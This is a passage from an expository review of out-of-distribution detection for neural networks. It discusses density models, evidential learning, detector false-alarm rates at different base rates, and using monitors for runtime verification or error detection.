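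Another example is harder to answer. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that correctly captures breed frequencies would make every dog look 100 times more suspicious than any cat, although both are familiar. A model of the two species alone would treat dogs and cats alike, which suits a user who wants to find other animals or objects. Both are valid descriptions of the data, so density alone doesn't determine which differences should count as unfamiliar, and the user has to decide.

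Experiments with real density models gave mixed results. When Li and colleagues made a density model of ImageNet features progressively less accurate, its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet, scored by its reconstruction loss, did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. Aldomà and colleagues concede that accurate density estimation is often infeasible for images and text, and that a low joint probability would not show whether the input or the label was the problem.

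A version of this proposal already exists in evidential learning, where Carlotti and colleagues define density-based evidence as the joint distribution multiplied by the number of training examples. Such methods share the problems of density models, and NatPN's reversed rankings on CIFAR-10 show that these can be serious.

### Imperfect detectors in use

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the confusion about uncertainty to researchers having too few terms for the quantities that interest them. They find that popular information-theoretic measures can be poor estimators of those quantities and still be useful for deciding which data to collect next.

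A detector's value depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and how serious its mistakes are. In the average result of Li and colleagues, a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and about a third of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it catches about 34 of those 100 and raises 495 false alarms, so a person has to check roughly 16 inputs for each unfamiliar one found. That may be worthwhile for medical scans but intolerable for a car that brakes at every alarm. If 20% are unfamiliar, as might happen after a change of camera or hospital, the detector catches about 670 and raises 400 false alarms, so most of its warnings are correct.

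*OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* recommends using detectors to notice subtle changes in the appearance of the data that make a network less accurate, rather than to find new classes. In a cost-benefit analysis of a system that outlines polyps in medical images, using detectors this way cut the expected cost per patient by more than 40%. The figure depends on the costs assumed for missed polyps and extra checks, and comes from a single application.

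Using a network's uncertainty to detect changes in appearance conflicts with the advice of Li and colleagues, who point out that designers deliberately build networks whose predictions stay the same under small changes of this kind. The better a network resists such a change, the less its predictions reveal it. The conflict is smaller if the operator only wants a warning when accuracy suffers, since a change the network handles correctly needs no warning.

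Some researchers would go further and change the goal. Guerin, Delmas and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that users should judge a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions, not how well it finds OOD inputs. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) similarly treats detecting misclassified and OOD examples as one task, defined relative to the deployed model. By this standard, flagging an ambiguous ImageNet photograph is often right, because the classifier is likely to get it wrong. Standard EDL would also look better, since it beat an ensemble at finding misclassified jets but not at finding unknown ones.

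Changing the goal to error detection does not help with the airplane, however. Every prediction on a new class is wrong, so an error monitor must catch those inputs too, even when the network labels them confidently. If new classes are rare in use, the monitor can miss them and still score well on average, so the average score is a poor measure of safety where a single missed object could cause an accident.
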